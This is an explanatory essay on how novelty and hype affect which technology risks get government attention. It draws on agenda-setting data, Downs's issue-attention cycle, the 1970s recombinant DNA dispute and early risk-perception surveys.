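# How novelty and hype shape which technology risks get policy attention

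## Policy attention and how to judge whether it is out of proportion

Policy attention is the time, staff, hearings, law-making and money that a government gives to a problem. All of these are limited, so officials seriously consider only a few problems at a time. Political scientists call this short list the agenda, and agenda-setting research is the study of how problems get onto it, stay on it and fall off.

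In disputes over biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI), some critics have complained that unfamiliar technologies with uncertain dangers draw officials' attention away from harms that are already killing or injuring people. Others have complained that governments wait for damage before they act. Both groups are comparing established harms, which are already occurring and documented, with anticipated risks, which are harms that have not yet occurred and that people infer from theory, early tests or forecasts. Both also assume that there is a right amount of attention, but they seldom state what it is. Judging whether attention is out of proportion requires a way to measure it and a stated benchmark for how much is warranted.

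### Why attention is scarce

Governments rarely lack information, but they have limited capacity to sort it. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), the political scientists Jones and Baumgartner describe a United States government that receives far more information than it can use, from its own agencies, interest groups, think tanks, universities and citizens. People can attend to only a few things at once, a limit that Jones and Baumgartner call a bottleneck, so they take up problems one after another and compare them badly. Governments partly get around this limit by dividing the work. Specialised committees and bureaus handle many matters at the same time, mostly out of public view, and adjust policy in small steps within existing law. A large change usually needs the president, Congress or the courts, which can take up only a few matters at a time.

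Jones and Baumgartner give the example of lawmakers who are busy with the fairness of the tax system while public health services deteriorate. By the time they turn to public health, the services need major repair, and problems have been building up in the management of public lands. A warning that would lead to action in a quiet year may therefore lead to none in a crowded one. There is some evidence of this crowding in Britain. In *Comparative Policy Agendas*, edited by Baumgartner, Breunig and Grossman (2019), Shaun Bevan and Will Jennings report that the economy tends to crowd other issues out of the Speech from the Throne, in which a British government announces its programme.

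*The Politics of Attention* notes that more Americans died in traffic accidents in the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001 than in the attacks themselves. Jones and Baumgartner add that most people would recoil from the suggestion that money should move from homeland security to road safety. They argue that people refuse even to make the comparison, which a rational allocation would require, but they do not say that the money should move. This illustrates their broader model of how governments process information, in which responses do not track the severity of problems.

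### How researchers count attention

In the early 1990s Baumgartner and Jones proposed to catalogue every US congressional hearing since 1947 by subject, but the proposal was turned down as impossible. That catalogue now exists as part of the US Policy Agendas Project. Baumgartner and colleagues report that the project holds more than a million records of government activity and that sister projects cover over a dozen other countries. For the American data, two coders independently assign each item to a policy topic, such as health or defence, usually from its title or summary, and then settle their differences.

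Jones and Baumgartner rank the records by how much effort they require from politicians. Bills require little, since any member of Congress may introduce one. A count of bills detects interest early, but it also includes routine business, such as the renewal of existing programmes, and many proposals that nobody expects to pass.

Congressional hearings are a fair sign that a problem has reached the agenda, because the minority party cannot schedule one alone, staff have to prepare it, and a committee can hold only so many. The US Policy Agendas Project lists 94,882 hearings for the years 1947 to 2013, but a count does not show what people said at them. Baumgartner and Jones had earlier recorded whether each item on nuclear power and pesticides promoted or criticised the industry. They found no way to do this consistently for every subject, and the general database leaves out positions and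 framing. This is a serious gap for a new technology, since twenty hearings on nanotechnology might be about its dangers or about how to stay ahead of foreign competitors.

Counting witnesses and noting whom they represent gives a fuller picture of policy attention than counting hearings alone, because a hearing with ten manufacturers and one toxicologist differs from one with those numbers reversed. But committees choose whom to invite, so the witness list reflects the committee's interests as well as the problem itself. It also leaves out private briefings and staff work.

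Laws are harder to produce than hearings, because both houses and the president must cooperate. The American project lists 20,403 laws from 1948 to 2014, roughly one for every four or five hearings. A count of laws misses attention that ended in stalemate, and it gives a minor amendment the same weight as a major act. Budgets come at the end of the process and are hard evidence of commitment, but they change slowly and by routine. The American budget series follows the government's accounting categories instead of the project's topics, and spending on a single technology may be scattered across defence, health and energy. Jones and Baumgartner also had no measure of implementation, so a well-funded programme that achieves nothing looks the same in their data as one that works.

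New organisations, such as an office or institute devoted to one technology, are easy to see but are perhaps the most misleading sign of policy attention. Governments create new bodies for problems that lack one. An old hazard such as road accidents already has a regulator, whose yearly work does not appear in any count of new offices. Counts of laws and hearings have the same bias to a lesser degree. A tally of new activity will therefore tend to favour new technologies even where officials spend more hours in total on old problems.

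Few datasets on policy attention record hours. Frank Häge's dataset on the working parties that prepare decisions for the Council of the European Union is an exception. It covers more than seventy thousand meetings from 1995 to 2014 and measures attention by their length.

Different measures of attention can show different trends. In the American data, the share of legislative activity devoted to health rose steadily through the 1970s and 1980s, while its share of presidential speeches and of the public's stated concerns stayed about the same. Health did not take up a significant part of all these agendas until the 1990s and 2000s. A claim that attention to health rose in 1980 should therefore specify whose attention and how it was measured.

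Researchers disagree about whether the counts measure what they should. Dowding, Hindmoor and Martin (2015), in *The Comparative Policy Agendas Project*, questioned what the method measures and how. Bryan Jones defended it as a measurement system in a reply published by the Comparative Agendas Project. Baumgartner, Bevan and Sebők (2026), in *Agenda-setting studies in public policy*, describe how automatic classification and AI have made much larger projects possible. These tools may eventually let researchers code the tone of every hearing, which the original project gave up as unworkable.

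### Novelty and hype

Novelty is how unfamiliar a technology or hazard is to the public and officials, regardless of what people claim about it. Hype is a rise in confident claims about a technology's future, whether optimistic or pessimistic, that goes beyond what the evidence at the time supports.

Novelty and hype can occur separately. If a factory starts using a new solvent that almost nobody has heard of and nobody makes claims about, the hazard is new but not hyped. Hydroxychloroquine was hyped but not new. Doctors had long prescribed it for malaria and lupus when, in 2020, several heads of government promoted it against COVID-19 on the strength of a few small studies. The hype took resources away from other problems. In *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, Intemann (2022) describes shortages for patients who needed the drug for its approved uses, and COVID-19 patients who refused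 to join trials of other treatments.

Scholars disagree about whether exaggerated warnings count as hype. Intemann uses the word only for exaggerated benefits and calls exaggerated risks "alarmism," but notes that other writers, including Timothy Caulfield and Peter Weingart, use "hype" for both. The broader usage suits the study of policy attention because exaggerated promises and exaggerated dangers can both put a technology on the agenda. Researchers can still distinguish the two. *The hype effect*, an experiment with 622 participants in the United States, varied the intensity of the hype in AI news videos separately from whether the outcome shown was good or bad, to see how each affected the credibility of scientists and journalists.

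Intemann's more important argument is that judging whether a claim is exaggerated requires not only comparing it with the evidence but also deciding how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Her example is bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical then common in plastics, including baby bottles. In 1998 the biologist Patricia Hunt found that BPA leaching from damaged cages was harming the eggs of her laboratory mice. She warned the public while the evidence for harm to people was still thin, and industry representatives called her an alarmist. People who think a possible danger to infants calls for a low standard of proof will say she was right to speak, while people who apply a stricter standard will say she exaggerated. The case also shows that a hazard can be new even when the product has been around for years.

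Novelty may also influence which studies reach officials. The National Education Policy Center (NEPC), in *Start Where the Pain Is*, summarises a 2024 essay in which Lee Vinsel complains that critics of technology tend to study the latest hyped inventions, which are not yet in wide use, rather than technologies that are doing damage now. If Vinsel is right, a legislature that followed the available research would tend to focus on new technologies even if it had no bias of its own.

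### Three benchmarks

The literature on policy overreaction has the same difficulty with standards. Maor (2019), in *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment*, defines an overreaction as a policy whose social costs bring no offsetting benefits, where both costs and benefits can be objective or perceived. On that definition, overreaction is a matter of both fact and interpretation. Naming the benchmark shows where people disagree, though it does not settle the disagreement. Policy attention can be judged against at least three benchmarks.

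*Harm so far* counts the deaths, injuries and losses that have already happened. It has the firmest evidence, but it gives no weight to disasters that have not happened yet.

*Expected harm* multiplies the size of each possible harm by its probability. This measure can include anticipated risks, but it relies on probabilities that often nobody can estimate well.

*The good that one more hour of attention would do* is the harm an extra hour of official work would prevent. By this standard, a smaller problem that officials could easily fix deserves more of their time than a terrible one they can do nothing about. Of the three standards, this is the closest to the decision a committee chair faces and the hardest to quantify.

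Officials can sometimes prevent more deaths by working on the hazard with the lower expected toll. Suppose hazard A kills 2,000 people every year, while hazard B has killed nobody but has a 1% chance of killing a million people within the next ten years. B's expected toll is 10,000 deaths, or 1,000 a year. Suppose also that an hour's work by officials would cut A's toll by only 0.01%, because people have worked on A for decades and the easy measures are already in place, but would cut B's expected toll by 0.1%, because little has been tried. An hour on A would then prevent 0.2 deaths a year, and an hour on B would prevent one expected death a year.

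| Benchmark | Hazard A | Hazard B at a 1% chance | Hazard B at a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year so far | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Deaths a year that one more hour prevents | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 |

B deserves no attention if we judge by harm so far, and half as much as A if we judge by expected harm. If we judge by the good that one more hour would do, the next hour should go to B, where it would save five times as many lives. A legislature that split its time evenly between the two would be giving B too much attention by the first two measures and, quite possibly, too little by the third.

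If the chance of B is 0.1% instead of 1%, its expected toll falls to 100 deaths a year, an hour's work on it saves 0.1 lives a year, and the next hour should go to A. An hour does equal good on either hazard when the chance of B is 0.2%. For a danger that has never occurred, the evidence will often be too weak to show whether the chance is above or below that threshold. Hype matters here, even if novelty does not, because officials who believe advocates' confident claim of 1% when the evidence supports 0.1% will move their hour from A to B and save fewer people. The opposite mistake can also happen, and with these numbers it is worse. Officials who treat a true 1% as 0.1% save 0.8 fewer lives a year for each misplaced hour, compared with 0.1 fewer for officials who believe the exaggeration. This is an argument for listening to thinly supported warnings, but a limited one, because advocates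 could put forward endless speculative hazards on the same reasoning.

A comparison of how many deaths one more hour of work would prevent on each of two problems holds only for that hour. As officials work on the problem where an hour does more good, they use up the easy measures there too, and each further hour does less good. By this benchmark, attention is in proportion when the last hour spent on each problem does the same amount of good. Deaths are a crude unit, and harms such as discrimination or the loss of privacy would need another one.

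Hindsight is a poor way to judge whether attention was out of proportion. Even if the 1% estimate is exactly right, B fails to happen in 99 cases out of 100, so an auditor who came back after ten years and looked only at the harm so far would nearly always conclude that the hours spent on B were wasted.

### What evidence would show a novelty effect

To show a novelty effect, a researcher has to establish that attention to a technology exceeds a named benchmark and that the technology's newness is the cause. The evidence has to count agencies' ongoing work on older hazards as well as new hearings and offices. Otherwise, the method itself will make the new technology look favoured.

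Evidence about the cause is harder to get. The cleanest study would compare hazards that differ in familiarity but are alike in expected harm and in what an hour's work could achieve. Another would track whether attention to a single hazard falls as people get used to it while estimates of its harm hold steady. A decline alone would not show that novelty was the cause. Anthony Downs's 1972 account of how public interest in a problem rises and fades, which he called the issue-attention cycle, attributes the decline partly to people discovering what a solution would cost. A researcher would also have to rule out a recent accident, a campaign by an interest group, and hype. Finally, an hour spent early, before companies have settled on a design and while the rules are still open, may do more good. Extra attention to a new technology would then be in proportion on the third benchmark and too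 high on the other two.

Comparing terrorism with road deaths is a good test of these requirements. Attention to terrorism after 11 September 2001 was far out of proportion if we count only the deaths in those few weeks. But terrorism was not new in 2001, and fear of another, larger attack or anger at an enemy who had acted on purpose would explain the response at least as well as unfamiliarity.

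## The issue-attention cycle and the dispute over recombinant DNA, 1972 to 1985

The public can lose interest in a problem that is as bad as ever. The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that this is the usual course of events in American domestic politics. He was writing when public concern about the environment had grown much faster than the environment itself had changed. He proposed that most major domestic problems go through five stages, almost always in the same order.

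1. *The pre-problem stage.* A bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups are alarmed, but the public pays little attention. Conditions are usually worse now than when the public takes notice. Downs gives racism, poverty and malnutrition as examples.
2. *Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.* Dramatic events, such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967, make the public aware of the problem. People also become confident that society can solve it soon.
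3. *Realising the cost of significant progress.* People learn that a solution would take a great deal of money and sacrifices by large groups, because the arrangements that cause the problem also benefit many. Cars cause smog and congestion, but millions of people like the mobility.
4. *Gradual decline of intense public interest.* Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid the subject, and others are bored.
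5. *The post-problem stage.* The issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals.

Downs thought that only some problems go through this cycle, and that they tend to have three features. A minority, usually under 15% of the population, suffers from the problem much more than most people do. The suffering comes from social arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. And the problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is. For example, when television stopped showing riots every night, interest in their causes fell sharply.

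Downs uses novelty to help explain why interest in an issue fades. By the time people tire of one issue, another is usually causing alarm, and Downs says that the newer issue makes a "more novel and thus more powerful claim" on attention. He does not measure this effect. He also means that the issue is new to the public, though its cause may be old, as with poverty when it became a national issue in the 1960s. His remark therefore gives little support to the idea that unfamiliar technologies attract attention more easily than familiar ones.

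Downs expected the institutions and programmes that governments create while public interest is high to almost always persist after it fades. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, founded for the War on Poverty, which still existed in 1972 and had some successful programmes, though its budget was far too small to end poverty. He therefore thought that a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention afterwards than one the public has never discovered.

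Downs's examples were all established harms, whereas the dispute over recombinant DNA, which reached the public two years after his essay, was about an anticipated risk.

### The pause, Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to cut DNA with enzymes that leave "sticky" ends, splice in a foreign gene and put the result into a bacterium, which copies it as it multiplies. They mostly used K-12, a laboratory strain of *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*). Other strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut.

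In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and his group planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, phoned Berg to object to putting tumour-virus genes into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg postponed that part of the work. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the worry spread from there. It is an insider's history, since Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, for most of the dispute.

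In June 1973 scientists at a conference in New Hampshire heard that the new enzymes could join almost any two pieces of DNA, and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The academy turned to Berg, and in July 1974 he and his colleagues published a request that scientists everywhere hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself in cells. They also asked for an NIH advisory committee, NIH guidelines and an international meeting.

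That meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975, with 16 journalists and about 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States. The participants agreed that most work could resume under safeguards matched to its estimated hazard and that some experiments should still wait. The safeguards were physical containment, which meant special laboratories and procedures, and biological containment, which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Only four or five people voted against the final statement. The evening before the vote, lawyers had described the lawsuits and outside regulation that scientists might face, and Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to reach agreement themselves.

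The conference had too few people who knew about infection. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked one working group which of its members had handled organisms capable of causing an epidemic, and they admitted having too little experience. He and a colleague presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass foreign genes to other gut bacteria, but the debate moved too quickly for most participants to weigh such evidence.

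Accounts differ on how the press covered Asilomar. *Doomsday*, a 1977 *Time* article, reported that newspapers had paid little attention to recombinant DNA before the conference and then ran "scare headlines". Fredrickson remembers the first stories by reporters who attended as mostly respectful. Senator Edward Kennedy held a hearing within two months of the conference. He complained, as quoted in *Germ Line Gene Editing*, that the scientists had been making public policy "in private".

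NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met the day after the conference and spent most of 1975 drafting rules. Its members voted on the size of dangers that nobody had observed, which Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, describes as "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". Fredrickson held a public hearing on the draft and issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratories to ones with airlocks and protective clothing. They applied only to NIH-funded research, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies said they would comply.

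According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, Fredrickson estimated that the dispute took a third to a half of his working hours from 1976 to 1978, even though he was also running the country's largest medical research agency.

### Cambridge and Congress

In June and July 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two crowded hearings about Harvard University's plan for a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who disliked Harvard, warned that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". *Current Opinion*, a report by the activist group Science for the People, records that the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed the two strictest levels of containment.

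The council also appointed a review board of residents who had never done biological research, among them a physician, a clerk and a nun who worked as a nurse. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and concluded unanimously that the work could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. In February 1977 the council adopted most of the board's recommendations and rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban.

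The scientists' voluntary pause may itself have alarmed residents. Bob Neer, a resident who later worked on the city's rules for private companies, told Cambridge Day (2026) that people had taken the pause as a sign of guilt, reasoning that scientists would not accept limits on harmless work. This is one man's memory after fifty years, but it fits the order of events. The newspaper also points to the Vietnam War, Watergate and the Tuskegee experiment, in which government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated. These events gave residents reasons to distrust official science that were unrelated to the newness of gene splicing.

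Attention in Congress peaked in 1977. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for members of Congress, lists hearings after Asilomar that add up to one day in 1975, one in 1976, nineteen in 1977, one in 1978, none in 1979, one in 1980 and two in 1981. In 1977 the committees mostly discussed safety and regulation. The 1980 hearing was about industrial uses of recombinant DNA, and the 1981 hearings were about commercializing academic research.

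Members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978. Some would have banned all of it pending a risk assessment, and others would have licensed laboratories. Two major bills got through committee, one in each house, but neither reached the floor.

Burke Zimmerman, in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a House subcommittee staff paper, gives one explanation for why the bills failed. He writes that Congress, the White House, NIH and most scientists agreed that the NIH guidelines were sound and should apply to everyone, including private companies. But the bills contained so much administrative detail that they kept attracting amendments, and he thought the most vocal scientists did not understand administrative law. He proposed a simpler bill that would have extended the guidelines for two years, with fines of $5,000. A similar House bill won committee approval in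 the spring of 1978 but also failed.

Two other disputes made a law less likely. Universities wanted the federal rules to override stricter local ones such as Cambridge's, while environmental groups and Kennedy wanted to keep local powers. Scientists also lobbied against the bills. *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a 1977 article in *Reason*, a libertarian magazine hostile to regulation, reports that 137 delegates at that year's Gordon Conference, a regular meeting of researchers, signed a letter opposing Kennedy's bill.

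In later models of agenda-setting, 1977 would count as a policy window, a short period in which action is possible, and it closed within about a year. Thirty House members had asked for an assessment of recombinant DNA in 1976, but Congress's Office of Technology Assessment did not publish *Impacts of Applied Genetics* until 1981, after the window had closed and NIH had relaxed many of its rules.

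### What changed minds

The most important evidence was about the bacterium *E. coli*. In June 1977 a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, brought together old and new findings, and afterwards most researchers no longer saw a serious risk that the K-12 strain would be turned into an epidemic germ. Some of this evidence had been available at Asilomar, and Fredrickson later wrote that the molecular biologists should have consulted experts on infection from the start.

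Some of the people who changed their minds had been among the most cautious. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, responded to the 1974 request by arguing for tighter restrictions than Berg's group wanted. In April 1977 he sent NIH a long argument for loosening the rules. His reversal is better evidence for loosening them than most of the lobbying, because he was arguing against his own earlier position, although the rules were also slowing research in his field.

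Researchers had also bred disabled strains of K-12 that could barely survive outside a test tube, and by 1979 they had done many experiments with no sign of harm. This was weak evidence that the organisms were harmless, because the researchers were working under containment, which could also explain why nobody got ill. Experiments designed to measure the danger could distinguish between the two explanations, but opponents of the research sued in May 1977 to stop one that NIH was planning. A federal court ruled for the government in March 1978.

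In *Molecular Politics*, Susan Wright argues that much scientific uncertainty remained when governments dismantled the controls, and that policy did not simply follow the scientific facts. She examines the Falmouth workshop and two similar meetings as both political and scientific events. Commercial interest in the technology was growing quickly meanwhile, and scientists who wanted to get on with their work had a motive to find the evidence reassuring. Even so, they appear to have been right, as no epidemic from recombinant DNA research has occurred in the half-century since.

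NIH relaxed its rules in steps, starting with a revision that took effect in January 1979. A year later it lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with K-12, the strain that about 80% of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research. In 1981, David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 request for a pause, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 for looser guidelines that remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, and NIH adopted them in April 1982.

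LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee delayed research by two or three years at most. He considers this delay reasonable given what people knew in 1975. The failure to include a procedure for changing the initial rules was probably a bigger mistake than the rules themselves, because it kept them almost unchanged for two and a half years while the evidence improved.

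The rise of the dispute fits Downs's account well. A few experts worried for several years before the public noticed, and alarm and a rush to act followed. The decline fits less well. Downs describes people who lose interest because solving a problem would demand too much of them, while the problem remains. Here the main burden fell on researchers, who were well organised and complained to Congress, and estimates of the danger fell at the same time. The drop in attention therefore cannot show that people simply got used to the technology.

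The institutions created during the dispute outlasted it, as Downs's model predicts. NIH's committee went on to review experiments in human gene therapy, and it survived the NIH director's attempt to abolish it in 1996. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) still provides for the committee that the city council set up in 1977, now under a new name. About 130 biotechnology companies hold permits in the city. Sam Lipson, who chairs the committee, says that settled rules helped to attract Biogen in the early 1980s.

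### The infections already on record

While Congress debated whether recombinant organisms might cause disease, laboratory workers were already catching diseases from ordinary ones. Robert Pike and S. Edward Sulkin spent decades collecting reports of such cases, and Pike published summaries in the 1970s. Their surveys cover 1930 to 1978 and record about 4,000 infections and more than 160 deaths. Byers and Harding compare these surveys with cases since 1979 in *Laboratory-Associated Infections* and write that comprehensive data are still lacking, so the true totals are probably higher.

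Everyone in the field knew that researchers could catch fatal diseases from their work. NIH had named a building, the Memorial Laboratories, for scientists who had died this way, and Berg visited it in 1971 to discuss SV40. Yet Fredrickson describes laboratories where researchers handled viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug as a barrier. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, finds that in 1970 the US government set mandatory safety standards for three main kinds of research: work with radioactive materials, with tumour-causing viruses and with human subjects. The three did not include work with ordinary disease-causing bacteria, which had been infecting laboratory staff for decades.

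Two conferences on laboratory hazards, both held at Asilomar and both organised with Berg's help, allow a rough comparison. At the first, in January 1973, about 100 scientists discussed the safety of working with viruses, especially those that cause tumours in animals. The organisers made no effort to invite reporters. Francis Black of Yale University said that five or ten deaths might be acceptable for the sake of progress against cancer. James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, replied that he could not accept them, because the dead might include people with no part in the research. The published proceedings did not mention recombinant DNA, and the discussion stayed mostly within the profession. The second conference, in 1975, led to a Senate hearing, new federal guidelines and a dozen bills.

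Novelty probably explains only part of why recombinant DNA drew more attention than ordinary laboratory infections. By 1975 scientists had publicly stopped some of their own research, which was itself news, and had invited journalists. Most importantly, the imagined accident with recombinant DNA could have started an epidemic among people who had never agreed to any risk, whereas ordinary laboratory infections mainly threatened staff.

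If we judge by harm so far, the attention was clearly out of proportion, since recombinant DNA had harmed nobody.

Expected harm gives a less certain answer. The surveys recorded a little over three deaths a year. An escaped organism that killed a million people would have had the same expected toll if the chance of such an escape was about one in 300,000 a year, or about one in 30,000 if the surveys missed nine deaths out of ten. In 1975 nobody could say whether the true chance was above or below these figures. By the end of 1977 there was a much stronger case that it was below them, at least for experiments with K-12.

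Ordinary laboratory safety looks neglected if we judge by how much good one more hour of work on it would have done, however dangerous recombinant DNA was. Banning mouth pipetting takes little effort, and the harm it would have prevented was happening every year. But some of the work on the new hazard probably helped with the old one, because good habits learned with K-12 also protect people who work with typhoid. The NIH guidelines required research institutions to set up biosafety committees, and the Cambridge City Council's ordinance called for written procedures and safety training for all staff doing recombinant DNA work.

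### Testing the cycle with federal organisations

Downs based his account on observation, without statistics. Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested it by counting changes to the US federal bureaucracy. Peters and Hogwood used the official *United States Government Manual* to identify 2,071 changes between March 1933 and July 1982. They classified each as an initiation (a new organisation), a succession (one organisation replacing another with similar work) or a termination, and sorted them by policy area and decade.

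Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Agriculture and commerce peaked in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s, welfare and transport in the 1960s, and energy and health in the 1970s. The peak decade's share of an area's changes ranged from 29% for natural resources to 67% for the environment. Peters and Hogwood also compared the peaks with 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of the twelve areas they could compare, organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four it peaked a decade later. Social welfare was the only area in which organisational activity peaked before public concern.

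They found that governments often change the bodies they create and sometimes end them. In commerce, successions made up 38% of the changes in the 1930s and 76% in the 1940s. Their figures for all areas add up to 786 initiations, 973 successions and 312 terminations. This supports Downs's claim that institutions usually persist, although they often persist in a different form.

Peters and Hogwood also report that activity was higher after the peak than before it, as Downs had predicted, by an average of 66%. The average covers only five areas: defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transport. Areas that peaked in the 1930s had no earlier data, and those that peaked in the 1970s had no later data. Education is an odd inclusion, because it had more changes in the 1970s than in the 1960s. Housing and urban affairs peaked in the 1940s and should have been testable, but it is not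 included.

The lengths of the "decades" are a further problem. The 1930s cover less than seven years, from March 1933, while the 1970s cover twelve and a half, because Peters and Hogwood added 1980 to mid-1982. This makes later activity look higher. Dividing their counts by the number of years gives a more mixed result:

| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes a year before the peak | Changes a year after the peak |
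|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transport | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Activity rose in three of these areas and fell in two. The largest rise was in defence, and the Cold War is a more likely cause than any cycle of public interest. The same correction moves the peak for natural resources from the 1970s to the 1930s. The finding that activity comes in bursts is still well supported, but the evidence that attention to problems stays higher afterwards is weaker than the 66% suggests.

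Organisations have some advantages as a measure because they have budgets and staff, and creating one usually takes a law or a formal decision. But Peters and Hogwood acknowledge that a reorganisation may move offices around without changing what they do, and that an agency may change its policy without changing its structure, as the Army Corps of Engineers did when it took up environmental concerns. Their method also gives every change the same weight, so a new department counts the same as a new bureau.

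The recombinant DNA dispute would hardly show up in such data. The episode, from the first call for a pause to the loosened guidelines of April 1982, falls inside the last "decade" in the data, so a count by decade could not show its rise and fall. The twelve bills created no organisation because none of them became law. NIH did the work through an advisory committee and a small office within an existing agency, and half of the office director's working time would not appear in the data.

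## Why unfamiliar hazards outrank familiar ones: risk research from 1978 to 1999

In 1978, while Congress was losing interest in recombinant DNA, psychologists in Oregon published the first of several studies of why people fear some hazards more than others. They asked people how new and how risky each hazard seemed, so the two ratings can be compared directly.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from statistics how much risk people accept. He assumed that society had already reached a roughly optimal balance between risks and benefits by trial and error, and concluded that people tolerate about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities such as skiing than from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives, that bring the same benefit. In response, the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people directly how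 much risk they would accept in *How safe is safe enough?* (1978).

Their raters were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands. Each rater considered 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, pesticides, smoking, skiing and vaccinations. Some judged the risk of dying from each item and others judged its benefits to society. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion. Everyone then said whether the current risk of each item was acceptable and, if not, how much safer it would have to be. Finally they rated every item on nine seven-point scales:

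- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether it kills at once or later
- how well the people exposed to it understand it
- how well scientists understand it
- whether skill or care can avert it
- whether it is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

The scales overlapped a good deal. For example, people who called a hazard new usually also said that those exposed to it did not understand it. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many overlapping scales with a few underlying dimensions, and found that two were enough. One, which they came to call "unknown risk," combines newness, poor understanding and delayed effects. The other, "dread risk," combines gut fear, the potential for catastrophe and the likelihood of death.

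The team later gave the same 30 items to students, to members of a business and professional club, and to experts on risk. These are some of the resulting ranks, with 1 as the riskiest:

| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Students | Business club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Handguns | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
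| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| Food colouring | 26 | 20 | 30 | 21 |
| Vaccinations | 30 | 29 | 29 | 25 |

*Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) compared these judgments with the best available estimates of yearly deaths. The experts' ratings followed the estimates so closely that the experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean annual deaths. The other groups' ratings followed them only moderately, partly because of how many deaths people expected in a disastrous year. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths in such a year, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a federal analysis, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year. A review panel concluded in 1978 that the study had understated its uncertainty,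 so its figures are not a firm benchmark for the public's fears.

Nuclear power, the usual example of a new technology that frightens people, is a poor test of novelty because raters put it at or near the extreme on every undesirable scale. They saw it as dreaded, involuntary and potentially catastrophic as well as new. The rest of the League's list is a better test. After nuclear power, its members ranked motor vehicles, handguns, smoking, motorcycles and alcohol as the riskiest, all of them familiar. Food colouring and food preservatives, which seemed fairly new, came near the bottom.

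In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein pooled 95 laypeople's ratings of 30 hazards. Across the hazards, perceived risk had a correlation of 0.71 with the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal and 0.68 with dread, but only 0.05 with familiarity. The higher a hazard scored on the dread dimension, the more people wanted its risks reduced and the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce them. Dread therefore explains most of the wish for regulation, and newness almost none of it.

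In the 1978 factor analysis, the dimension closest to unfamiliarity accounted for 59% of the variation and the other for 21%. These percentages measure how much the 30 hazards differ from one another on the nine scales, not what makes people afraid.

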